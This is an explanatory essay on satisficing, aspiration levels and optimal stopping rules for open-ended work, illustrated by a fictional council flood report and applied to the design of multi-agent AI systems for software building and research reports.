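# Satisficing and Stopping Rules for Open-Ended Work by People and AI Agents

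## Why open-ended work has no natural end

A stopping rule is a rule for deciding, from what one knows so far, whether to continue a piece of work or end it. Some tasks come with one, such as adding up a column of figures, where a person stops at the bottom of the column. Research, planning and design are open-ended, meaning that no agreed yes-or-no test shows when they are finished, so somebody has to judge that the result will do. The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of how people make that judgement. His term for it, satisficing, means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it, without looking for the best. Scholars in economics, psychology and management have argued for decades over when satisficing is sensible. The problem now also applies to programs built on language models, which carry out research and planning tasks over many steps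 and need a way to stop.

### The flood report

In a fictional example with illustrative figures, the council of a small riverside town asks a planning officer for a report on options for protecting the town against flooding. About 250 houses stand on ground at risk, and the council wants the report before it sets next year's budget. After six weeks the officer has a draft that compares a river wall, wider culverts (the pipes that carry streams under roads) and a storage basin in the fields upstream. For each option, she has estimated the cost and the number of houses it would protect. The council is the overseer, meaning that it commissions the report and will accept or reject it but does none of the work.

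The officer cannot tell by rereading the draft whether she has finished. She could get a second price for the wall, ask the farmers upstream whether they would sell, or model a heavier storm. She could add a fourth option, such as fitting flood doors and raising the wiring in the lowest houses. Any of these would probably improve the report a little, and each would lead to others.

Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that nearly all public policy problems are "wicked", in the sense of tricky or malignant. Anyone who solves a "tame" problem, such as an equation or a forced checkmate in five moves, can see that it is solved, but they wrote that wicked problems have "no stopping rule".

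Rittel and Webber argue that a planner cannot first understand a wicked problem and then solve it, because what she needs to know depends on the solution she has in mind. If she thinks of flooding as water coming over the riverbank, she needs river levels and the height of the wall, but if she thinks of it as too many houses on low ground, she needs planning records and land prices. Understanding and solving are therefore a single process, and no criterion establishes when she understands the problem well enough. Rittel and Webber also argue that chains of cause and effect in a society never end. A storage basin changes the drainage of the farms around it, which affects what the farmers grow, and so on. They conclude that the planner can always do better.

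Other properties on their list of ten rule out the obvious ways to decide when to stop. The officer cannot work through a complete list of solutions, because nobody can prove that such a list is complete. She cannot check whether her answer is correct, because answers to wicked problems are only better or worse, and the householders, farmers and taxpayers who judge them have different interests. Waiting for the outcome does not help, because a flood scheme has consequences for decades after she delivers her report.

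Rittel and Webber's argument is conceptual. They illustrate it with cases such as street crime and poverty but offer no measurements. They first write that the planner can always do better, then say only that additional effort "might increase the chances of finding a better solution". The weaker claim is enough to show that the work has no natural end, but it leaves open whether the additional effort would be worth making, which is usually what the council and its officer want to know.

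Rittel and Webber observe that planners stop for reasons external to the problem. They run out of time, money or patience, or they decide that the result is good enough, the best they can do within the limits of the project, or simply one they like. A council might object that the reason is not external if its commission required the report to compare at least three options, each with a cost, because that standard would be part of the task the officer received. Rittel and Webber would presumably reply that choosing three was itself a judgement, which the council had merely made earlier. Both points seem right. Setting a standard in advance does give the work an end, but whether that is a good place to stop depends on how good the standard is.

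### How much structure such work can take

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) bears directly on how far anyone can set such standards. Simon asked whether the artificial intelligence programs of his day could handle work such as architecture. He listed six features that make a problem well structured, the first of which is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanical process for applying it. He called problems that lacked some of these features ill structured, and argued that no sharp boundary divides the two kinds.

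Simon's analysis of chess complicates the contrast that Rittel and Webber drew between tame and wicked problems. Their chess example was a set puzzle, mate in five. Over a whole game, a player has no usable test for the best move because the calculation is far too large, and she must keep revising her view of the position as her opponent replies. Simon concluded that chess is well structured when a player is choosing a single move but ill structured over the whole game.

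Simon described the design of a house in the same way. An architect starts without a definite test of a good house. As the work proceeds, the architect draws on memory and reference books for the requirements of one part after another. The heating system, for instance, has to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, and a proposed system either does so or fails. Simon found the same pattern in a 1920s account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments, each with a fairly clear task, helped settle the final details, and they dealt with conflicts between their requirements at round-table conferences.

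The officer can borrow this method. She can check whether the estimate for the wall includes land and maintenance, and whether all three options assume the same storm. But Simon acknowledged that people who solve the parts separately tend to neglect the connections between them, and that a late change can undo something settled earlier. Some criteria "may simply remain dormant" because nothing in the process brings them to mind. If the officer never thinks of sewers that back up into cellars, her checklist will have no item about them, and the report will pass. Dividing the work therefore gives her ways to test the parts but not the whole. Simon wrote that the battleship's overall design process met none of his six criteria.

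### Taking the first option that will do

By then Simon had long since proposed a way of choosing under such conditions. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a paper of 1955, began from the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his options, knows what may follow from each, and can rank every outcome against every other. Simon saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform these computations, or could. He put a simpler procedure in their place:

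1. Examine the options one after another, in whatever order they turn up.
2. Class each as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with no finer grades.
3. Take the first satisfactory one and stop searching.

The aspiration level is the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and it may move as the search goes on. When several things matter, an option has to reach the minimum on each, so the person choosing never has to convert one into another. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note in *Satisficing*, their survey of the research, that the word "satisficing" came a year later. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, date the term "bounded rationality", the usual name for Simon's wider approach, to 1957.

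Suppose the council will accept any scheme that protects at least 200 of the 250 houses and costs no more than £4 million. The officer looks first at the wall, which would protect 230 houses for £6 million, and rejects it on cost. She then rejects wider culverts, which would cost only £1 million but protect only 90 houses. The basin would protect 210 houses for £3.6 million, so she stops searching. A low wall combined with flood doors might have protected 240 houses for £3 million, but under this rule she has no reason to look. If she had examined that combination first, she would have recommended it. Simon acknowledged that the choice depends on the order in which people consider their options, and said that in many cases no theory predicts that order.

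Simon also anticipated the objection that a sensible person wants the better of two satisfactory options. He gave the example of a man selling a house who would accept $15,000. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, though anyone would prefer the second. Simon replied that the seller may never have both offers at once, since offers often arrive one at a time and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. This reply suits house sales better than reports, because the officer can return to an option she set aside last week.

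The officer can apply the rule to the report itself as well as to the choice of scheme, treating successive drafts as the options and stopping at the first one that meets the council's standard. The rule fits drafts less closely than offers for a house, because the offers are separate from one another, while each draft grows out of the last and may be worse than it.

Simon's case for the rule is that it saves a great deal of computation. He tried it on two middle-game chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight for each player, allows about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations. This was a rough estimate from two positions, but the difference is so large that the estimate doesn't need to be precise.

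Simon thought limits on knowledge mattered as much as limits on calculation, and he had encountered them early, in a 1934–35 study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he recalls two managers who could not agree how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. His economics books advised them to compare what an additional dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, because nobody knew how to measure that, and because one manager saw a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. An engineer and a social worker on the flood project could easily end up in the same position.

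In the evidence that Artinger and colleagues review, satisficing typically does worse than calculating the best choice when people know all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It can be highly effective when they cannot foresee all the outcomes. The flood report is mostly a case of the second kind, so satisficing is worth taking seriously here, though this doesn't guarantee that a particular standard is a good one.

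### Three reasons to stop

A person can stop open-ended work because it meets the standard, because more work wouldn't be worth the time or money, or because they have reached a limit. People confuse these reasons in conversation, but each requires different knowledge. To apply a standard, a person needs only the standard and the draft. To judge whether another week is worthwhile, they have to estimate what it would add, including what they might find in places they haven't looked. To apply a budget limit, which is a cap on time, money or steps, they need to know only how much is left, and the work ends when the budget runs out, whatever its quality.

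Simon's rule of stopping when an option meets a standard differs from that of the economist George Stigler, who analysed the purchase of a second-hand car in 1961. Stigler's buyer keeps searching until the cost of another inquiry equals its expected return. Simon objected that this requires estimating costs and returns in a situation already too complex for full calculation, whereas a satisficer needs only some idea of how good an option to look for. He allowed that the two rules might coincide in the long run, if experience kept adjusting the aspiration level. A council that commissions one flood report in a generation gets too little experience to make that adjustment.

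Most of the reasons Rittel and Webber listed for why planners stop are limits, such as time and money, or standards, such as "good enough". None is clearly a judgement that another round of work would not be worth doing, unless running out of patience counts as a crude version of one.

The same reasons apply when a machine does the work. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, working in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a web search, and ordinary software called the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again with the task and the updated record. The run usually ends when the model replies without requesting another action. The harness can also end the run at a budget limit, or reopen it after the model has stopped, for example when the output fails a check. The General Problem Solver,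 an early program that Simon discussed in 1973, needed a description of the goal or a test for having reached it before it could begin, but an agent can begin from a one-line request for a report on flooding. Whoever sets it to work must therefore settle whether the model, the harness or the council decides that the report is done.

### Stopping too early and going on too long

Whoever decides when to stop can make two errors. Premature stopping means ending the work when doing more would have been worth the time and money. Endless work means continuing when doing more is no longer worth it, whether the worker repeats earlier work or only polishes it. Because both definitions depend on whether more work is worthwhile, a report can meet its standard and still have stopped too early if the standard was low. A report that ran out of time may have stopped at about the right moment by luck. Endless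 work is easier for an overseer to notice because it increases the bill, while the report won't show an option that the officer never considered.

Fixing a tendency to stop too early often leads to stopping too late, or the reverse, because the usual fix is to move a single threshold. Artinger and colleagues point out that the aspiration level determines both the quality of what a searcher accepts and the length of the search. With a higher standard, a person or agent rejects more weak drafts but also keeps revising adequate ones.

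Suppose the council commissions ten reports a year, and another week on any of them costs £1,000. Three arrive too early, and for each of those the extra week would prevent a £3,000 mistake. The other seven are ready, and the week would add nothing. If the council requires an extra week for every report, it spends £10,000 to avoid £9,000 of losses, and seven reports go on too long instead of three stopping too early. If it drops the requirement, the three mistakes return. If it could tell which three were unfinished, it would spend £3,000 to save £9,000, so it has more to gain from learning that than from any rule that treats all ten alike.

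## Setting a standard of good enough before the work starts

The council can tell which of its ten reports are unfinished only if it has said beforehand what a finished report contains. It has already set a standard for the flood scheme, which must protect at least 200 houses and cost no more than £4 million. A standard for the report is harder to write because the council wants several things from a report, and one that does well on most of them can still be useless.

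### A minimum for each dimension

In a 1953 memorandum, Simon had already set out his rule of setting a minimum for each thing that matters. He wanted it to cover a person who compares two jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of the work but has no common unit for them. It also covers a group whose members each have their own minimum, and a choice with several possible outcomes, each of which has to be bearable. The flood report raises all these difficulties, because householders, farmers and taxpayers want different things and nobody knows how heavy the next storm will be.

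An illustrative standard for the report might have five minimums. The last column shows how the officer's six-week draft does on each.

| What the council judges | Minimum | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Range of options | Three schemes of different kinds | Wall, culverts and basin |
| Cost | A price for each scheme that includes land and upkeep | Complete |
| Protection | Houses protected by each scheme in the same storm | Complete |
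| Land | A written answer from every owner whose land a scheme would use | No farmer asked yet |
| Clarity | Two councillors who are not engineers can name each scheme's main risk after reading the summary | Both could |

Suppose the council instead marked each dimension out of ten and asked for an average of seven. The draft could score nine on four dimensions and two on land, average 7.6, and pass. But the officer means to recommend the basin, which would stand on the farmers' fields, and if they refuse to sell, her price and her count of houses are useless. Under separate minimums the draft fails, and she knows she has to call the landowners. The council also never has to decide how many landowners' answers equal one more price, a kind of comparison that Simon's two playground managers in Milwaukee could not make.

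People seem to choose this way without instruction, at least in small matters. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked people's eye movements while they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate minimum for each attribute predicted the choices much more closely than one in which good attributes make up for bad ones. When participants found a packet that met every minimum, they checked a little more information about it before they stopped.

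A study of banks offers evidence on whether a fixed standard gives good results. Aikman and colleagues built a short decision tree for the Bank of England that flags a bank as vulnerable if its leverage ratio, a measure of its capital against its size, is below 4.1 per cent, whatever its other figures are. Artinger and colleagues report that the tree predicted which banks were vulnerable better than a standard statistical model that weighed the indicators together.

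Separate minimums have faults too. A scheme that protected 195 houses for £1.5 million would fail the council's test, while one that protected 200 for £4 million would pass, though most councillors would surely prefer the first. Each added minimum also makes a draft less likely to pass. A draft with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each minimum would meet all of five 59 per cent of the time, and all of twenty only 12 per cent. A looser rule, which Artinger and colleagues call tallying, accepts anything that meets a set number of the minimums, such as four out of five. But it would pass the draft with no landowner's answer in it. The council would do better to set minimums only for faults that make a report unusable, and judge the rest by its general opinion of the work.

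### Raising and lowering the level

The council could take its first figures from its last report and from what neighbouring towns accepted. According to the research on firms that Artinger and colleagues review, managers similarly base their targets on their own recent results, earlier targets and what other firms achieve. If the council knew the odds and cost of each further try, it could calculate a reservation value, the level at which one more try gains on average exactly what it costs. Otherwise, it has to guess a level and correct it.

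Simon proposed what he called a vague principle for adjusting the level. The level rises when a searcher finds satisfactory options easily and falls when she finds them with difficulty. He expected this to leave her with about one satisfactory option, whether she started with too many or none. He also described another response to failure, which is to keep the level where it is and look for more options, and he thought more persistent searchers would rely on this more. So if no scheme costs less than £4 million, the officer can add flood doors to her list before she asks the council for more money.

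In Artinger and colleagues' summary of Simon's later version of satisficing, a searcher who finds nothing satisfactory within a fixed period changes the aspiration level by a set amount and keeps searching. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but someone still has to choose the period and the amount.

The economist Reinhard Selten developed the idea for goals that have no common unit, first with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and then alone in 1998. In his aspiration adaptation theory, as Artinger and colleagues summarise it, a person sets an aspiration level for each goal on a grid of steps. She also ranks the goals by which level to adjust first, though the ranking can change as she goes. After examining an option, she lowers a level that the option missed and raises one that it met. When she can raise nothing further, she takes the option that meets all the levels.

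Suppose the steps are 20 houses and £500,000, the council ranks protection above cost, and the officer first examines the basin, which would protect 210 houses for £3.6 million. It meets both levels, so she raises the protection level to 220 houses, which the basin doesn't meet. Next she examines the low wall with flood doors, which would protect 240 houses for £3 million. It still passes when she raises the protection level to 240. Only 250 houses are at risk, so she can't raise the level by another step, and she lowers the cost ceiling to £3 million instead. She knows of no scheme that would protect 240 houses for £2.5 million, so she stops.

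With the fixed level, she stopped at the basin. Selten's procedure led her on to the combination without anyone having to say how many houses are worth a million pounds. But she had to examine another scheme and judge that £2.5 million could not be achieved. That judgement could be wrong if a scheme she has never heard of would achieve it.

### How car dealers lower their prices

The best field evidence of people adjusting an aspiration level comes from used-car dealers, who set an asking price as their level and wait for a buyer to meet it. Artinger and Gigerenzer's *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market* (2025) reports that 97 per cent of 628 German dealers priced this way. The study tracked 16,356 cars of two BMW models on a large online platform for 15 months from December 2010, following each car from the first day of its advertisement to the last. It also included interviews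 with 55 dealers.

Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Adaptive Heuristic Pricing*, an earlier paper on the same data, sorted the dealers by how they changed their prices. About half, 320, started near the middle of the price range for matching cars, held the price for 24 days on average, lowered it and repeated this until the car sold. Another 171 held the first price for 47 days, then shortened the wait to 40 days and then 37. A further 117 started lower and never changed the price. The 97 per cent includes this last group, who set a level but did not adapt it. Without them, the share falls to 78 per cent.

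The dealers also adjusted the waiting time to local conditions. For each additional competitor in the region, they held a price for about 3 per cent less time, which makes sense if more competitors and buyers give a dealer quicker evidence that a price is too high. But the local conditions Artinger and Gigerenzer measured account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in waiting times. They estimate that the dealers made a profit of 18 per cent per car, against 7 per cent if they had drawn their prices at random from a range, as one standard economic model of such markets assumes. This comparison leaves out other sensible ways of setting a price.

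Most of the dealers lower their asking price by modest amounts at regular intervals, and this habit is useful for anyone who commissions reports. A dealer who does this doesn't have to decide again on each bad day whether he is being realistic or just tired of waiting for the car to sell.

One part of the dealers' method, lowering the price as time passes, doesn't carry over to the council's reports. For 14 per cent of the cars, Artinger and Gigerenzer found a matching car at the same dealer, on the same day, at a different price. They attribute this to one of the two having been on sale longer, so that the dealer had already cut its price. A council that lowered its standard as time passed would accept from a slow officer a report it had refused from a quick one. A dealer who cuts a price too soon also bears the loss himself, whereas an officer who lowers the standard for her own report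 passes the loss to the council and the people in the 250 houses.

### Levels that are too low or out of reach

If the council asked only for two schemes with a price for each, the officer could meet its standard in the second week. Her first defensible draft would become the report, and the standard would give her no reason to ring the farmers. If the council asked her to cover every risk to every resident, no draft would pass, and she would keep returning to whichever part she had neglected longest.

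In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) analyse a simple learning rule in which both failures follow from one formula. A learner repeatedly chooses among options, each with a fixed but unknown probability of success. It scores each option by multiplying the option's share of all tries so far by the gap between the option's success rate and the target, then picks the option with the highest score.

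Suppose one option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. With a target of 50 per cent, both are good enough. The learner scores each option by multiplying its share of tries by the difference between its success rate and the target. If eight of the first ten tries happened to go to the weaker option, and the success rates so far match the true ones, the weaker option scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the better one 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The learner picks the weaker option again, which raises that option's share of tries and therefore its score, so the learner can settle on it for good. With a target of 70 per cent, only the better option passes, and the learner tends to find it and stay with it.

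A target of 100 per cent makes every gap negative. An option with few tries has the score closest to zero, so the learner keeps going back to whatever it has tried least. In this example, the scores balance when the better option gets two-thirds of the tries and the weaker one gets a third. The learner keeps to that proportion indefinitely, losing about seven successes in every hundred tries however much it has learned.

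Shinriki and colleagues simulated a learner choosing among eight options with random success rates, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With the target fixed at 100 per cent, the cumulative loss grew linearly. Letting the learner lower its target based on the evidence reduced the loss. The target stays high while any option other than the leading one remains poorly tested, and falls towards the leading option's success rate as the learner gathers evidence that all the others are worse. Each calculation starts from the original target rather than the last reduced one, so the target can rise again if the evidence changes.

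In these simulations, the learner gets a clear success or failure after every try and can try again thousands of times, whereas the officer gets one report and hardly any feedback. Only one part of the result transfers to the officer's case, which is that the learner lowers the target only after testing the alternatives.

### Writing the standard for an AI agent

An AI agent needs a written standard even more than the officer does, since she can ask a councillor what he meant. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has published two designs for agents that build software over many hours. In its November 2025 design, one agent broke the user's specification into a list of features, and a second built them one at a time and left written records for the next session. The list made clear what remained to be done but was a weaker guide to whether a finished feature worked.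 Applications from these earlier harnesses often looked impressive but turned out to have real bugs when someone tried to use them.

The 2026 design addresses that gap. A planning agent turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A building agent then works through it in stages called sprints, and a judging agent tests the result by clicking through the running application as a user would. Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will make and how to verify it. The judge reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The builder starts writing code only after they agree.

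The judge grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a score below the threshold on any one fails the sprint. In earlier work on web page design, the same engineer had put extra weight on design quality and originality, which seems fair since the model was already competent at the rest. For software that has to run, the engineer instead set a minimum score for each criterion.

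The engineer tested the arrangement on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The plan had 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. A single agent given the same sentence produced a game that didn't respond to the player's input. The three agents produced one that worked, with some odd physics and a wall the player couldn't jump past, at more than twenty times the cost. The comparison covers only one request, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the contract because the two systems differed in several ways. The judging agent had been too lenient at first and needed several rounds of adjustment.

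The engineer told the planning agent to specify what to deliver and to leave out the technical detail, because an early mistake there would spread through everything built on it. Similarly, the council should ask for a price that includes upkeep and let the officer choose how to get it. The engineer also found that the criteria changed the work before anyone had graded it. First attempts at web pages were noticeably better when the builder had the criteria in its instructions, and a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Careless wording in a standard is therefore likely to affect the result.

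With a newer model, Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and kept one check at the end. The engineer also kept the planning agent, because without it the builder started work without a specification and made a less complete application. A more capable worker apparently needs fewer intermediate standards, but it still tends to set its own standard too low.

*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to research reports, which are closer to the officer's problem than software is because they can't be tested by running them. The system, built at Salesforce, first outlines the questions a report has to answer. It does this without searching, so that easily found material doesn't decide what the report is about. A planner turns the outline into steps and assigns an agent to each. Before starting, the agent writes down the conditions under which its step is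 complete. For a step on Japan's elderly population, the conditions included the number of people over 65 in each of four years, their share of the population and the growth between those years, with sources from three named institutions and a note wherever the sources disagreed. The agent also excluded some material, such as regional breakdowns.

The main test was a set of ten sales briefings on different customers, which Choubey and colleagues scored against 124 questions. To build the list, they drafted questions, asked three experienced salespeople which ones mattered, kept only those on which all three agreed, and added some that the salespeople suggested. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed.

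| Version | Questions answered well | Coverage, from 1 to 5 | Calls to public search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82% | 4.31 | 327 |
| Without completion conditions for each step | 74% | 4.02 | 224 |
| Without the check of the outline | 71% | 3.94 | 216 |
| Without the outline | 67% | 3.80 | 198 |

Without the conditions, the agents stopped sooner, searched about a third less, and wrote worse briefings, and the whole run was only four minutes shorter. Choubey and colleagues call this drop in quality the largest, which is right if each later version in the table also lacks the parts removed before it. If each version lacks only one part, the outline mattered more than the conditions. Either way, the figures support writing down early what the report has to cover.

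The evidence is narrower than the table suggests. The ten briefings all follow one template, the company tested its own system, and language models did part of the scoring. On a public benchmark of research questions with no template, a simplified version of the system with a single research agent scored 53.4, about one point ahead of its nearest rival. On the sales briefings, a stronger model answered 73 per cent of questions well, against 82 per cent for a weaker one, partly because it sometimes added unneeded material outside the template. The council might therefore also state what the report need not cover, such as the next village downstream.

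### Changing the standard midway

Any standard written before the work starts will be partly wrong, because the officer learns about the problem by working on it. In week four she may discover that cellars in one street flood from the sewers, and the standard should then have a sixth minimum. Changes should therefore be allowed, but the worker, who is usually best placed to see that a minimum is mistaken, also gains most from dropping it.

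The AI systems divide this power in different ways. In Choubey and colleagues' design, each agent writes the conditions for its own step and decides whether it has met them. The planner can add or change steps after comparing the results with the outline, but the plan is frozen after a fixed number of rounds. Anthropic's builder needs the judge's agreement to settle a contract, and the two negotiate again before each sprint, so both can regularly change what counts as done. Neither system gives the person who wanted the work a say in the detailed terms, which may be tolerable for a game but is less so for a flood defence.

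For the report, it makes sense for the officer to propose changes and the council to decide on them. She can make small changes without a meeting if she records them. If getting an answer from the council takes a month, it should name one councillor who can answer in a day. Otherwise, she will make the decision herself and present it as an interpretation of the standard.

An honest revision of the standard is based on something the worker has learned about the problem. Suppose the officer has answers from eight of the twelve landowners and asks to drop the rest. If one of the four has died and nobody can speak for the estate until spring, the council has a good reason to drop that answer, one that would have applied in week one if it had known. If the officer hasn't phoned the other three, the only new fact is that the deadline is near. The council may still decide that it can't wait, but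 then it should say that it stopped because of the time limit, not that the report met the standard.

The council can also ask whether she would have proposed the change if the draft already passed on that point. Someone revising honestly will sometimes raise a minimum, or add one like the minimum for sewers, even though that makes more work for her. If every change makes the current draft pass, the council should be suspicious, even when each has a plausible reason.

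The council should record the old standard beside the new one. Shinriki and colleagues' learner recalculates from its original target each time, and a council that compares each proposal with its first standard, rather than the last reduction, will notice when five small reductions have added up to a large one. If it agrees to go without the missing answers, the report should list the farms that haven't answered, so that councillors voting on the basin know whose consent they don't have.

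## Working out whether another round is worth its cost

If the council knew what another try would cost and how good the result was likely to be, it could calculate its standard instead of guessing it. Economists and computer scientists have solved this problem exactly for several simplified kinds of search, but every solution requires the searcher to know a lot beforehand.

### The point at which another try breaks even

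Finding a reservation value means comparing the cost of one more try with its expected gain. Suppose the planning officer has an AI agent that writes a complete flood report from scratch each time she runs it. She scores each draft from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. No draft affects the next, and she can always go back to an earlier one. Running the agent and reading the result costs 2 points, meaning the council would accept a report 2 points worse to avoid the expense and delay of another run.

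Call the score of her best draft so far R. If the next draft is worse, she keeps the one she has and gains nothing. The chance that it is better is (100 − R)/100. A better draft lies on average halfway between R and 100, so it gains her (100 − R)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more try, (100 − R)²/200, and at the reservation value this equals the cost:

(100 − R)²/200 = 2, so (100 − R)² = 400 and R = 80.

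If her best draft scores 70, another run would gain 4.5 points on average at a cost of 2, so she runs the agent again. If it scores 85, another run would gain about 1.1 points on average, so she stops.

One draft in five scores above 80, so she needs five drafts on average. The draft she accepts averages 90, and subtracting 10 points for the five runs leaves 80, the same as the reservation value. The average net score always equals the reservation value when every draft has the same chance of each score and she can run as many as she wants. If a neighbouring town offered her a finished report worth more than 80 before she began, she would do better to take it than to run the agent.

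The equation does not include the number of drafts she has already made or their cost. After six poor drafts the threshold is still 80, because the seventh has the same chances as the first. Even if all her figures are right, about one search in nine will run past ten drafts, so a long search alone does not show that the threshold is too high.

If a run cost only half a point, the equation would give (100 − R)² = 100 and a reservation value of 90, and she would need ten drafts on average. A lower cost per run justifies a higher standard and more drafts, although in this case her total cost falls from 10 points to 5. She gets this saving only if reading a draft also takes less of her time, because she still has to read every draft, however cheaply the agent writes it.

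### When the officer is wrong about the scores

Suppose the agent can't produce a report that scores above 70 because it has no access to the town's drainage records. Its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 70, but the officer still believes they run to 100. Under her rule, she keeps running the agent until a report scores 80, so she never stops, and each run costs 2 points. With the true range, the equation is (70 − R)²/140 = 2, which gives a reservation value of about 53 and an average of about four drafts.

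The opposite mistake does less harm. If scores run to 100 but she believes they stop at 70, she accepts the first draft above 53 and ends up about 8 points worse off on average than if she had waited for one above 80.

She can learn from the drafts. If the scores ran to 100, the chance of ten drafts in a row below 70 would be less than 3 per cent, so after such a run she has good reason to lower her estimate and recalculate. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices, the economists' name for reservation values, still give the best rule for a large class of ways in which a searcher might revise beliefs about the options while examining them. She still needs an initial belief about how high the scores might go, and if it is too low, she may stop before she has seen enough drafts to correct it.

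### Options that differ in cost and promise

An officer seldom chooses between identical tries. She might spend next week on a second price for the wall or on an idea that will probably fail but would save a fortune if it worked. The economist Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a problem of this kind. His searcher, Pandora, faces a number of closed boxes. Each has its own opening cost, its own delay and its own odds for the reward inside, and she may keep only the best reward she finds. His rule has three steps:

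1. Calculate a reservation price for each closed box from its own cost, delay and odds, as if it were the only box.
2. Open the box with the highest reservation price.
3. Stop when the best reward found so far is higher than the reservation price of every box still closed.

Without such a rule, Pandora would have to consider every order of opening the boxes and every reward she might find. Weitzman called this a task of "unwieldy proportions" when there are more than a few boxes. Under his rule she needs one number per box, and adding a box doesn't change the numbers of the others.

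His example is a research department that can develop either or both of two production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10 per cent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The reservation prices, about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha, give the same order.

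*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work since Weitzman, explains why the searcher in a case like this does better to open the riskier box first. Opening the safer box first saves her nothing, because she will then open the riskier one whatever she finds. If she opens the riskier one first and it succeeds, she can stop.

The same thing can happen with flood schemes. Suppose the council will build the basin unless the officer finds something cheaper, and she has two ideas. A smaller basin on another site has an 80 per cent chance of saving £200,000 and costs £10,000 to investigate. Using a disused railway embankment as a dam has a 20 per cent chance of saving £900,000 and costs £30,000 to investigate. Each idea on its own has an expected net gain of £150,000. Weitzman showed that, without discounting, the reservation price of an option that either succeeds or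 yields nothing is its expected net gain divided by its chance of success. The reservation price is £187,500 for the smaller basin and £750,000 for the embankment, so she should investigate the embankment first.

The plan is worth £270,000 if she starts with the embankment, only £2,000 more than if she starts with the smaller basin. Stopping at the right point matters far more. If she investigated the smaller basin first and stopped as soon as it succeeded, the plan would be worth only £180,000. Even with a saving of £200,000 in hand, she should go on to investigate the embankment, because its reservation price is much higher than that.

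How the odds are divided among rewards below a box's reservation price has no effect on that price. Weitzman explained that Pandora could open the box at any time, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of a reward high enough to end the search. For the same average reward, a box with more widely spread rewards has a higher reservation price. Because Pandora opens the most promising boxes first, the level she should accept falls as the search goes on. It is therefore sensible for an officer to lower her standard after her best ideas have failed, provided she lowers it to what the remaining ideas are worth.

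Weitzman listed what his model leaves out. Rewards are independent, so opening one box reveals nothing about the others, whereas a survey of the riverbed would change the officer's estimates for both the wall and the basin. Pandora can't open two boxes at once, abandon a box halfway or discover a new one, and she has no deadline. A budget limit can reverse the order, since alpha would be the right choice if the research department could afford only one project. Weitzman thought something like his rule should hold in more realistic cases, but wrote that it "does not readily generalize".

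Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, removed the requirement that Pandora inspect a box before taking it. Without that requirement, the best order of inspection and the best time to stop can both differ from Weitzman's. Councils are often in this position, since they can save the cost of an investigation by adopting a scheme that nobody has investigated properly.

### A program that watches its own progress

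In the cases so far, each try has produced something separate. More often, an officer improves a single draft and has to judge how much another week will add to it. Computer scientists face a similar question with anytime algorithms, programs that can be interrupted at any moment and give better answers the longer they run. A program that plans a delivery route, for example, can find one at once and then keep shortening it.

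*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) gives a method for deciding when to stop such an algorithm. The method needs a performance profile, a table built from many earlier runs. For each level of quality the algorithm may have reached, the table lists the probability of reaching each other level after another interval of running. The method also needs a measure of what an answer of a given quality is worth at a given time. In the simplest case, this is the value of the answer minus the cost of the time spent on it.

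If progress is predictable, the operator can set the running time in advance. Otherwise the program has to check its progress as it runs. The simplest check compares the value of stopping now with the expected value of running for one more interval and then stopping, and continues only if running is worth more. Hansen and Zilberstein call this the myopic approach. They proved that it gives the best stopping point if the check takes almost no time or computation and if, once another interval isn't worth running, no later interval would be either. The second condition holds whenever improvements get smaller as quality rises and further delay doesn't become less harmful as time passes.

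The officer's identical drafts meet that condition, so she needed to look only one try ahead. Not all work does. Hansen and Zilberstein cite a program for calculating probabilities whose results were expected to stay flat in the near term but improve substantially after some further steps. A rule that considers only the next step would stop the program before it reached those later gains.

Suppose the officer is considering a groundwater study that takes three weeks, at 2 points a week. It adds 12 points to the report, all at the end. If she looks only one week ahead, she stops, because she would lose 2 points and gain nothing. Looking three weeks ahead, she would lose 6 points and gain 12, so she starts the study.

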